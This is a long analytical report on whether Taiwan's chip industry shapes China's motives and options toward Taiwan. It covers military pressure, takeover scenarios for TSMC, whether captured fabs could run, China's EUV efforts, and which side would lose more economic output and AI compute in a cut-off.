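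Chinese pressure on Taiwan has risen and fallen with Taiwan's elections and its relations with Washington. If chips were a major reason for the pressure, we would expect it to have grown with the chip industry. The pattern is the best evidence that Beijing's aims are mainly political, but it is weaker evidence about its aims today. TSMC took a clear lead in manufacturing only around the end of the 2010s, and Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so there have been only a few years in which to observe any motive that depends on chip denial.

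### Did the October 2022 controls bring more military pressure?

Daily counts from Taiwan's defence ministry show that the yearly number of Chinese military aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area larger than its airspace in which it tracks approaching aircraft, rose steeply in 2021 and 2022. The number hardly changed in 2023, the first full year of the general chip controls, then rose steeply again in 2024. We would not expect this pattern if the controls had caused a surge.

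The timing of China's large military exercises also follows political events more closely than chip controls. China held one in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, two months before the controls. It held another in April 2023 after Tsai met Pelosi's successor in California, and a third in May 2024, three days after Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, became president. Beijing gave Taiwanese "separatism" and foreign interference as its reasons.

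China's naval deployment in December 2024 was probably a response to Lai's travels rather than to American chip controls. Taiwan reported the deployment, one of the largest in the region for decades, about a week after the United States tightened its controls on 2 December. But Lai had just returned from a tour of the Pacific with stops in Hawaii and Guam, and China usually protests when a Taiwanese president visits American territory. Beijing had already responded to the chip controls on 3 December by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

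Beijing has tended to respond to chip controls with trade measures and to political events with military activity. Still, we can't rule out that the controls had some effect on military pressure. The controls came nine days before the party congress that gave Xi a third term, and China's forces were already getting more aircraft and ships, so flights would probably have increased without any dispute. Patrols are also a poor measure of plans for war, because if losing TSMC's best chips had made Chinese leaders somewhat more willing to invade, they would have had good reason not to reveal it with extra flights.

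### What do intelligence agencies and experts think?

American intelligence agencies have better evidence about Chinese plans than anyone who relies on published material, although they reveal little of it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released their latest annual assessment on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The agencies found that China has no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable, and that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

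The Pentagon had sounded more alarmed a few months earlier. It said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 and was working on ways to take the island by "brute force" if needed, Air Force Times reports. The two judgments are compatible because armed forces routinely prepare for wars their leaders have not decided to fight.

The intelligence agencies also think Beijing prefers to unify with Taiwan without force, but threatens force to compel unification if necessary and to counter what it sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise. If Chinese leaders decided that Washington was using Taiwan's fabs to hold China down, chip controls would add to this grievance. The agencies' assessment "drew ire" from Beijing, according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that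 Taiwan was China's internal affair.

Surveys of specialists are more informative about China's methods than its motives. In late 2023, CSIS and a Taiwanese defence institute surveyed American and Taiwanese experts, and far more of them thought China could impose a quarantine or a blockade than thought it could successfully invade. If they are right, a Chinese leader who wanted to act soon would probably choose a quarantine or a blockade, whatever the motive.

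### Wanting Taiwan and choosing the moment

If TSMC and all its factories disappeared, China would still claim Taiwan for all the reasons in the white paper. In that sense, Sacks is right that chips are not a motive for unification. But the factories could still affect when and how China acts.

Sacks concludes that China is unlikely to attack Taiwan in order to gain TSMC, or to be deterred by the prospect of finding the company's fabs destroyed. Like his doubts about the silicon shield, this conclusion fits a leader who has already decided on war better than one who can still wait or try less extreme measures.

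Even a small influence on timing could matter, because a war would be a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing's political aims create a 1% chance of war each year and that chip denial raises this to 1.3%. Over ten years, the chance of war would rise from about 10% to about 12%, though politics would still explain most of the risk.

The AI boom is shifting Taiwan's trade towards the United States, which may influence Beijing's timing in a way that has little to do with export controls. Beijing's peaceful strategy relies on economic ties to draw Taiwan closer. The 2022 white paper noted that the mainland had been Taiwan's largest export market for 21 years, and the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 promises further economic integration, according to Xinhua's *Mainland outlines measures to boost cross-Strait integration in next five years* (2026). But by late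 2025 Taiwan was exporting more goods to the United States than to China for the first time in over two decades, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) reports. The commission, which advises Congress, adds that this limits the effect of Chinese economic pressure.

Taiwan's economy grew by 8.68% in 2025, so Beijing's promise to rescue it from stagnation is not very tempting. If Chinese leaders concluded that trade would never persuade Taiwan to unify, they would be closer to the third case in which the Anti-Secession Law allows force, when peaceful unification is no longer possible. Taiwan's success in chips could then make war more likely even if nobody in Beijing wanted the chips. Chip export controls probably help shift Taiwan's trade away from China by closing part of the Chinese market to its most valuable products, but American demand for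 AI hardware would have shifted trade towards the United States anyway.

Chips could also affect how Beijing acts against Taiwan. The Financial Times column in The Straits Times suggests that export controls may have made it less harmful for China to disrupt the supply chain that serves America, since China is building one of its own. A quarantine that frightened away TSMC's foreign suppliers would then seem less damaging to China. If Beijing hopes to own working fabs one day, it has a reason to choose slow pressure over missiles.

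McCallion worries that an American military build-up around Taiwan could lead Beijing to attack before its chances get worse. This worry about timing is unrelated to the chip trade.

### Taking over TSMC without an invasion

The Baker Institute scenario, in which China forces the purchase of 51% of TSMC, shows how chips could shape Beijing's methods. Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson call it a low-probability, high-impact event. In the scenario, China spends three months firing missiles into the sea around Taiwan in intermittent "exercises" and makes ships and aircraft stop at mainland ports and airports for inspection. Meanwhile, Xi telephones TSMC's main suppliers and customers to promise that chips, coal and gas will get through. The offer for the TSMC stake comes only when food and fuel are running low on the island.

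Collins and Erickson doubt that the United States and its allies would respond by cutting TSMC off. The world would still need its chips, and Beijing could keep selling them to American companies so that those companies would lobby for a settlement. China could also reward some U.S. allies with supplies and punish others. After the purchase, it could stop TSMC from building fabs abroad and steer new ones to the mainland. This would give Beijing TSMC's output and power over everyone else's access to it, without having to capture the fabs by force.

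The plan is impractical because TSMC's chairman could not sell the company even if he wanted to. When Collins and Erickson wrote in 2023, American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei, and the largest shareholder was a Taiwanese government fund. If the Americans did not sell, a buyer would need nearly all the other shares for a majority. American authorities could also refuse to recognise sales made under military threat, and Taiwan has blocked less alarming deals. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed company, offered to buy stakes in three Taiwanese chip testing and packaging firms, and all three deals collapsed after Taiwan's government began a security review.

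Collins and Erickson suggest making a takeover harder still by giving Taiwan's government a "golden share", which would let it veto any controlling stake, as the British government can with the engine maker Rolls-Royce. They also propose giving TSMC's employees shares that would become void if a Chinese buyer took control. But legal defences would help only if Taiwan's government was willing to use them. A government facing hunger and power cuts might approve the sale itself, so Collins and Erickson also recommend anti-ship missiles, mines and air defences to make a long quarantine dangerous for China.

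The scenario also fits badly with the motives stated in Beijing's own texts. If the sale went through, China would own most of TSMC, but Taiwan would still have its own president, army and flag. A leader who wanted Taiwan for the sake of national rejuvenation would have given up the advantage of surprise and risked war with the United States for control of a company. Beijing might accept the sale as a first step towards unification, since controlling TSMC would give it enormous influence over the island. But if Xi could force Taiwan to sell its most important company, he would probably demand political concessions as well.

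## Could China run TSMC's factories after seizing them?

TSMC's suppliers might keep serving the company after a forced sale, but after an invasion their governments would probably forbid it. The newest fabs would then stop within weeks or months, and China would probably need years to restart them without foreign help. It could restart older production lines much sooner, because Chinese companies already run similar ones.

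Former TSMC chairman Mark Liu gave the best-known statement of this view in a CNN interview broadcast on 31 July 2022 (Taipei Times). "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, adding that an invasion would leave its factory "not operable" (NBC Bay Area). Liu said the fabs depend on a constant connection with the outside world for chemicals, materials, spare parts and engineering support (van Gerven, *TSMC chairman*).

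The quotation is reliable, since Liu said it on television. But he had an interest in discouraging an invasion, and he did not say how quickly the fabs would stop or whether anyone could eventually restart them.

### What would a captured fab run out of?

ASML's support for its EUV machines would be the hardest thing to replace. TSMC has bought more of these machines than any other company. They need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to unnamed sources in *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report reprinted by the Bangkok Post. TSMC does some routine maintenance itself, so the machines would not all stop as soon as ASML's engineers left. TSMC does not publish how many spare parts it holds. China makes no machine that could replace ASML's. Pham and Scholten point out that ASML itself depends on two German companies,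 Trumpf for lasers and Zeiss for mirrors.

Other machines deposit thin films, etch them and look for defects. Many of the best come from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. China has substitutes for some of them. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but this is a weak comparison because KLA mainly makes inspection machines. Even if all the Chinese tools were good enough, refitting a 3-nanometre line with them would be slow, because engineers tune each step to a particular machine and a change at one step can spoil the next.

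Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, spoils within months even in cold storage, so TSMC can't keep a stockpile that lasts for years. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make nearly all photoresist for EUV light, while Chinese companies mostly make photoresist for older processes. A substitute would also have to be extremely pure. In early 2019, one bad batch of photoresist forced TSMC to scrap so many wafers in Tainan that it lowered its sales forecast.

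Governments can find it hard to cut off such supplies completely. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of EUV photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean fabs kept running because Japan still approved some exports and companies found some supplies elsewhere. An embargo would have to be much tighter to stop production at a captured TSMC.

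Design software is less urgent, because a captured fab could print chips that customers had already designed without needing the software itself. The patterns are on photomasks, the plates whose images lithography machines project onto the wafer, and TSMC has masks for the chips it is making. An occupier could in principle go on printing Nvidia's current processors without Nvidia's consent, but it would still need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea, to turn them into accelerators. New designs would require software. Pham and Scholten name Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens as the main suppliers, and Chinese alternatives don't yet cover everything an advanced design needs. Huawei has its own designs but would have to rework them for TSMC's newer processes, which could easily take a year.

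An occupier would also need thousands of TSMC's engineers, because much of what they know isn't written down. Some would flee or refuse to work. Others would probably stay because they had families to feed, as people did in many of the occupations Liberman studied. China also has its own experienced engineers, including some SMIC hired from TSMC. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would evacuate its key staff, partly because someone would have to work out which people were irreplaceable. But threats are better at making engineers do routine tasks than at making them solve problems. If half the chips on each wafer suddenly came out faulty, an engineer could deliberately fail to find the cause, and nobody could prove it.

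Power and water would be the easiest inputs for an occupier to restore. China could repair power lines and pumping stations, and ship fuel to an island it controlled. But even an undamaged fab takes time to recover from an outage. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to get production back to nearly normal, even though its suppliers were all willing to help.

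A fab needs EUV support, other tools, chemicals, software and designs, engineers, power, and water all at once. The same few governments control most of the foreign supplies, so a captured TSMC would probably get either nearly all of them or nearly none, depending on whether those governments acted together. If the chances of getting each of the seven things were independent, a hypothetical 80% chance for each would give a 0.8⁷, or about 21%, chance of getting them all.

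Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them up, because they would damage the economies of everyone involved. China could offer to sell chips to any country that let its companies supply the fabs. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could each block production alone, so China would have to win over all three.

### Can ASML switch the machines off remotely?

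Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines. Two of its sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they asked what would happen in an invasion. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American agencies Bloomberg contacted did not reply. The Bangkok Post and the Taipei Times carried the same report, so their versions don't confirm it independently.

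Bloomberg's sources said ASML could force its machines to shut off through the access it has for servicing and updates. Pham and Scholten write that ASML and TSMC reportedly developed a "kill switch system", which sounds more like a device built for the purpose. The Register found it unclear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory, and ASML told the site only that its machines need a great deal of maintenance.

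A remote shutdown is plausible, but the command needs a working connection, and China might cut Taiwan's undersea cables at the start of a war. Sending the command on a false alarm would halt much of the world's supply of advanced chips, but by the time troops reached the fabs, the connection might be gone. Engineers with enough time might also find a way around a software lock. The shortage of spare parts is better documented and harder to get around.

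### What could China still get out of the fabs?

China could probably get TSMC's older lines running within months if the buildings survived. Lines that make 28-nanometre chips don't use EUV, and China has plenty of people who know how to run them, including at TSMC's fab in Nanjing. But these lines would add little to what China can already do, since its companies have been quickly building their own fabs for older chips.

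TSMC's 7-nanometre lines would be more useful. Its first 7-nanometre process also worked without EUV, using immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography instead. As Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, immersion machines shine 193-nanometre light through a thin layer of purified water, which sharpens the pattern. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer patterns in fewer steps. SMIC uses immersion machines to make Huawei's processors, including the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. SemiAnalysis judged its performance equal to that of a three-year-old flagship phone.

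With some reworking, Huawei could probably make its Ascend accelerators on captured 7-nanometre lines, so China might gain a useful amount of AI compute even if TSMC's EUV machines never ran again. This is the strongest objection to the claim that captured fabs would be worthless.

Chinese fabs have also survived the loss of American support before. When the October 2022 controls came out, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA stopped supplying advanced tools to SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, and began withdrawing staff from YMTC's fabs, according to Tom's Hardware. Both companies kept producing chips, and SMIC went on to make better ones. But a captured TSMC would face a much wider cut-off. ASML has continued to sell and service some machines in China. The Dutch government has brought servicing and certain spare parts for less advanced equipment under its licensing rules, a minister told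 the lower house of parliament in 2024.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, might soon show more clearly how long fabs can run without ASML. Dutch MPs asked the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), whether it could stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China and servicing them there. If it did, outsiders could see how quickly Chinese fabs ran into trouble. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. But James puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

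An occupier could also keep some EUV machines running by stripping others for parts, as Russian airlines have done with Western aircraft since 2022. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by May 2024, so TSMC probably has around a hundred. Suppose China had to strip a quarter of the remaining machines each year to repair the rest. Of 100 machines, 75 would be running after one year and 42 after three. This assumes that different parts fail in different machines. If they all needed the same short-lived part, stripping some machines would not help for long.

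China's most lasting gain might be knowledge. Its engineers could take the machines apart and study TSMC's records of how it makes its chips. Those records would help SMIC even if TSMC's own fabs never reopened. But this advantage would come over years, and China is already learning a lot about ASML's machines without a war.

### How close is China to making its own EUV machine?

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported on a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Unnamed people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines and finished it in early 2025. They said it generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was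 more realistic.

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits light, which mirrors then focus. The main weakness of China's prototype is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. TSMC's machines would be especially valuable to the project because they contain the mirrors it can't make.

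ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology came out in 2019. China should be faster because it is copying a design that works. It may also have more of ASML's technology than the company knows. In June 2026 a Dutch MP asked about a Bloomberg report that American officials were worried that EUV technology was in China despite the controls. In *Antwoorden van de minister van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking op vragen*, Sjoerdsma (2026) confirmed having seen the report. ASML had told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

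The news since then has mostly been about light sources, which are only one part of the machine. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time, a Shanghai startup called Langdao Silex exhibited a light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to measure the light at the plasma, while ASML measures what remains after the mirrors collect it. Even at 125 to 150 watts by ASML's stricter measure, ASML's own sources were still far too weak for mass production.

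Langdao says it needs three to five years to commercialise its prototype EUV light source. About 90% of the parts are Chinese, but imports of some key remaining parts are blocked and the Chinese versions are less stable, according to staff quoted in 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reported in late November that another startup, EUVIC Optics, had raised about $7 million to develop its own prototype light source. That is about 3% of the price of one ASML machine. EUVIC's founder says the prototype can already help to inspect chips and develop photoresists.

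Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks Beijing may be publicising prototypes to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. He notes that China claimed some years ago to have built a less advanced lithography machine, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results.

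These doubts apply more to the startups than to the Shenzhen project, which Beijing has tried to keep secret. A startup that exhibits at trade fairs may be well behind the state's own engineers. China could plausibly print test chips around 2030, but making enough reliable machines to supply an industry would take longer.

A working Chinese EUV machine would both strengthen and weaken China's motive to seize TSMC. China could keep captured fabs running more easily because it could make some of the parts, but it would also need those fabs less. If the programme went well, the second effect would probably be larger, since building fabs at home would cost much less than a war. The most worrying years would be those when China could repair ASML's machines but could not yet build many of its own.

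Beijing's decision would depend on what its leaders believed about China's ability to run TSMC's fabs. If project managers exaggerate their progress to keep their funding, as Kim's remark suggests they might, Xi could overestimate that ability.

### What happened when Nexperia split in two?

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how a company can split when rival governments control different stages of its production. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. In 2025 the company, then owned by China's Wingtech, made most of its wafers in Europe and sent about 70% of its products to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

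At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the loss of important technology and production. A Dutch court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. In early October Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The Chinese business told its staff to follow local managers rather than head office, and in late October head office stopped sending it wafers. Honda had to cut car production in North America, and other carmakers warned they might run short. In November Beijing began allowing exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the two halves of the company remained in dispute and the Chinese half turned to Chinese wafer suppliers.

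Nexperia's managers in Dongguan kept control of the buildings and staff, but that did not give them wafers. Control of a captured TSMC fab would likewise not give Chinese managers the imports it needs. Nexperia's chips use old and simple processes, so its Chinese half could look for replacement wafers at home, but Chinese suppliers could not replace what a 3-nanometre fab imports. The Dongguan plant also had Chinese managers and a willing workforce from the start, and there had been no fighting over it.

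The dispute also supports Yadav and Reason's doubts about sanctions. Chips that cost a few cents each disrupted the car industry, and the Dutch government suspended its order within about seven weeks. Governments would be angrier after an invasion and less willing to compromise, but losing TSMC's chips would do them far more damage.

### Should anyone threaten to destroy the fabs?

In 2021 the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army War College's quarterly that the United States and Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs. They called this a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" and wanted Beijing to see Taiwan as harmful to hold as well as difficult to take. They suggested that destruction could be automatic once an invasion was confirmed, so that Beijing could not hope for a last-minute reversal. eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion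 of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman* linked TSMC chairman Liu's remark to this proposal, but Liu was describing fabs that would stop working even if nobody destroyed them.

Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made the same point to legislators in October 2022. He said TSMC could not keep producing without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's, so even if China got hold of the "golden hen", it "won't be able to lay golden eggs" (quoted by Tom's Hardware from Bloomberg). Yadav and Reason cite this as a sign that Taiwan would prefer to sabotage selected equipment, but the quotation doesn't mention sabotage.

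Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, has revived the idea of destroying the fabs. According to Sacks's article for CFR, he compared it to Britain sinking the French fleet in 1940 to keep it from Nazi Germany. The comparison is poor because Germany could have used captured French warships fairly soon, whereas China would need years of foreign help to get much output from TSMC's newest fabs.

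Sacks thinks the United States could disable the fabs without force by barring American companies from supplying them. He also warns that talk of destroying the fabs helps Beijing persuade the Taiwanese that Washington sees them as pawns. In 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused the United States of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Yadav and Reason add that Washington might have less incentive to fight for the island once the fabs were gone, and that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy them as a hint that help was not coming.

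They see sabotage as a more credible last resort. Photomasks, for example, are easy to damage and hard to make. Taiwan might be able to repair the fabs if it won, and its leaders could order the sabotage without committing to it in advance. Sabotage would be most useful on the 7-nanometre and older lines, which China might otherwise be able to restart without much foreign help.

Like the fabs' dependence on foreign suppliers, all of these plans weaken China's motive to acquire the fabs but not its motive to deny their chips to the United States. A threat to destroy the fabs could even make denial easier. If the United States had promised to destroy them as soon as an invasion began, Beijing could expect an invasion to cut off the American chip supply without having to destroy the fabs itself.

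## Who would lose more if Taiwan's chips stopped flowing?

Cutting off Taiwan's chip supply would hurt both China and the United States, so it makes sense as a way to set America back only if America would lose more of something Beijing cares about. China's economy would probably shrink more than America's. But the United States would probably lose more AI compute, because American developers get nearly all their new accelerators from Taiwan, while China makes some of its own.

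### Which economy would shrink more?

In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for American chip companies, hired the consultancy McKinsey to study what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. The study was confidential, but in early 2026 Mickle described its findings in the New York Times article *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Bloomberg Economics (2026) has since published its own estimates and the assumptions behind them. The Bloomberg figures in the table are losses in the first year. Mickle doesn't say what period McKinsey's figures cover.

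| Estimate | What happens | China's output | US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, reported by Mickle | No chips from Taiwan | −16% | −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China | −11% | −6.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Year-long blockade | −8.9% | −3.2% |

China loses more in every row of the table, largely because so many of its factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and other goods. The gap is smaller in dollars because the American economy is larger. McKinsey put the losses at $2.8 trillion for China and $2.5 trillion for the United States.

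Nobody outside the industry can check McKinsey's method, and its figures are getting old. Since 2022, American growth has come to depend much more on AI, and China has built many fabs for older chips. Both changes would narrow the gap between the two countries' losses.

Besides the loss of chips, the war estimate from Bloomberg Economics assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, that American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, that shipping is disrupted across East Asia, and that financial markets panic. A good part of China's 11% loss therefore comes from fighting the United States, and China would suffer it even if Taiwan made no chips.

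The blockade estimate is a better guide to the effect of losing the chips, although it also includes new tariffs. It assumes the world loses 62% of its supply of the most advanced logic chips (processors, not memory) and 31% of less advanced ones, and that output of goods such as smartphones falls by 60%. It also assumes the blockade lasts a year, which Bloomberg Economics thinks unlikely.

The American losses could be larger than the table shows. Bloomberg Economics left out Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals and magnets, and it warns that a crash in AI shares could be worse than it modeled. Neither the bans nor a deeper crash seems likely to make America the bigger loser in a blockade, because its loss would have to nearly triple.

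These losses may not deter Beijing. When officials briefed American chip executives on the danger in 2021, the executives doubted that Xi would take Taiwan, because doing so would damage China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told them to reconsider.

Still, a blockade would be a very expensive way to slow American AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that China invests the equivalent of an American Chips Act in its chip industry every year. McKinsey's figures imply a Chinese economy of $17.5 trillion. If the yearly investment is about $52 billion, losing 8.9% of that economy would equal about 30 years of investment. Money alone can't buy China an EUV machine, but a leader who wanted to narrow the AI gap would have to think war was worth far more than anything else he could do with those resources.

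### Which country would lose more compute?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI would suffer far more than Chinese AI, because China is building its own chip industry while most other countries depend on Taiwan. They think an invasion could turn the West's lead in AI chips into a decisive Chinese advantage. They don't estimate how large the effect would be or how long it would take.

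An example with invented numbers shows what the answer would depend on. Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute, growing 2.5-fold a year, and a rival has 2 units, growing 1.6-fold a year. The starting ratio of five to one is close to the ratio of American to Chinese shares of high-end AI computing power that Pham and Scholten cite. After an attack, the leader can add only 2 units a year, from fabs outside Taiwan.

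| After two years | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Attack; rival keeps growing 1.6 times a year | 14 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Attack; rival's growth falls to 1.2 times a year | 14 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

The attack improves the rival's relative position in both cases. Even if the rival could add no compute at all, the ratio would then be 7 to 1 instead of 12 to 1, because the country that expects to grow faster has more growth to lose. So Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect, even if China also depends heavily on Taiwan.

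Whether China would gain a decisive advantage depends on how fast it grows. If it kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would overtake the leader in the fifth year. At a factor of 1.2, it would need 17 years, and the leader would have built more fabs long before then.

The leader in the example never drops below 10 units, because accelerators already in American data centres can keep running without TSMC as long as they have electricity. Some would fail and be harder to replace, but operators could take parts from other machines or accept a slightly smaller cluster. AI companies could still serve customers, finish training runs and write more efficient software.

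American companies would lose the compute they had expected to add. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, 60% of the compute in use at the end of any year is less than a year old. If new supply stopped completely, they would have lost little after a month, but after a year they would have only 40% of what they had planned for. They also have no large reserve of accelerators. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a shortage of its chips, not of electricity, was holding back data centre construction.

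### How many AI chips could America make without Taiwan?

In the example, the leader gets 2 new units a year, but the real number could be higher or lower. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) uses the commonly cited figure of about 90% for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, compared with 62% in Bloomberg Economics' estimates. The lower figure is based on 2024 factory capacity data and probably includes older processes, so the higher one is likely closer to Taiwan's share for AI accelerators.

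Most of the American supply would come from TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. Its first fab, which makes 4-nanometre chips, began volume production at the end of 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the fab was still increasing output and had begun to contribute to profits. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and was preparing the ground for a fourth. Construction of a fifth phase was due to begin on 4 December 2026, according to *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (The Korea Times, 2026).

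The second Arizona fab should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year after its equipment started to arrive. If the third follows at the same pace, it will be producing by about mid-2028. TSMC has also applied for tax breaks for a site in Brazos County, Texas, but it has not committed to building there, and the plant would not open until 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

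Even one fab could supply a lot of AI processors if it made nothing else. Tom's Hardware assumes a single advanced production unit processes 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yielded enough good processors for 20 accelerators, that unit could supply nearly 5 million accelerators a year. Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm also use TSMC's Arizona fab, but in an emergency the US government could order TSMC to prioritize AI chips.

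Packaging would probably run short before wafers did, because AI chips made in Arizona still go back to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC was applying for permits for a packaging plant in Arizona in early 2026, and Amkor, an American packaging company, is building one nearby. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMKR Stock Gains After-Hours*, the first phase of Amkor's plant will have 33,000 square metres of cleanroom, and a second phase, to be built between late 2027 and the end of 2029, will add 60,000. Until these plants can package accelerators in large numbers, a cut-off could leave Arizona with processors that nobody can use.

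Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory. Most of it comes from South Korea, which Bloomberg Economics expects to lose 23% of its economic output in a war over Taiwan. The example's 2 units a year may therefore be too high for 2027, and too low for 2030.

Samsung and Intel could eventually make up some of the lost supply. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two fabs in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is its first major customer, and Intel is expanding in Arizona, according to Jacobs. But a chip designed for TSMC's process can't be made on Intel's or Samsung's without extensive changes, and Stratechery notes that getting a chip working on a new process takes years. Nvidia could use these fabs in a crisis only if it had already prepared designs for them.

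TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants, Wei said in the company's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, which it makes in Taiwan, to more than double in 2027. Mickle reports an industry forecast that American chipmaking capacity will grow by half by 2030 but still account for about 10% of the world's production, much as it did in 2020. America will therefore be able to make more chips without Taiwan each year, but it will also have more and more to lose there.

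### How fast could China's compute grow?

China's position after an attack would depend mostly on Huawei's accelerators and on SMIC, which makes them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the export controls, so he had reason to give a low number, and SMIC has expanded since then. But even several times that number would be a small fraction of what TSMC makes for American companies, especially since each Huawei chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best.

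Chinese production also relies more on foreign suppliers than it appears to. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a processor that TSMC had made, apparently ordered by another company. China's memory makers lag behind their South Korean rivals, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. If a war also cut off foreign parts for SMIC's machines, China's growth could easily fall by as much as in the last row of the table.

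The export controls have two opposing effects on this. China's compute still grows partly through Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. As the controls cut off these chips, more of China's growth comes from Huawei and SMIC, so China would lose less in an attack. That moves it towards the case where the ratio drops to 2.7. But the controls on chipmaking machines slow SMIC's growth, which moves China towards the 4.9 case. On these numbers, controlling chips strengthens the denial motive and controlling machines weakens it, which fits Thompson's preference for selling China chips but not machines.

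### What would China gain by waiting?

If Beijing ever wanted to attack in order to slow American AI, an attack would achieve less with each year it waited. In the example, waiting would greatly reduce the rival's benefit from attacking even if the leader never built another fab, because the rival can't reach accelerators that are already in the leader's data centres. The decline is usually explained instead by the prospect of America having more fabs of its own.

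Suppose the rival's compute grows by a factor of 1.6 every year, whether or not it attacks. If the rival attacks now, the leader has 18 units after four years and the rival has 13, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. If the rival attacks in two years, the leader has 62.5 units at the time of the attack and 66.5 by the end of year four, so the ratio is 5 to 1. If the leader has also built enough fabs and packaging plants by the time of the attack to add 30 units a year, it has 122.5 units by the end of year four and the ratio is more than 9 to 1.

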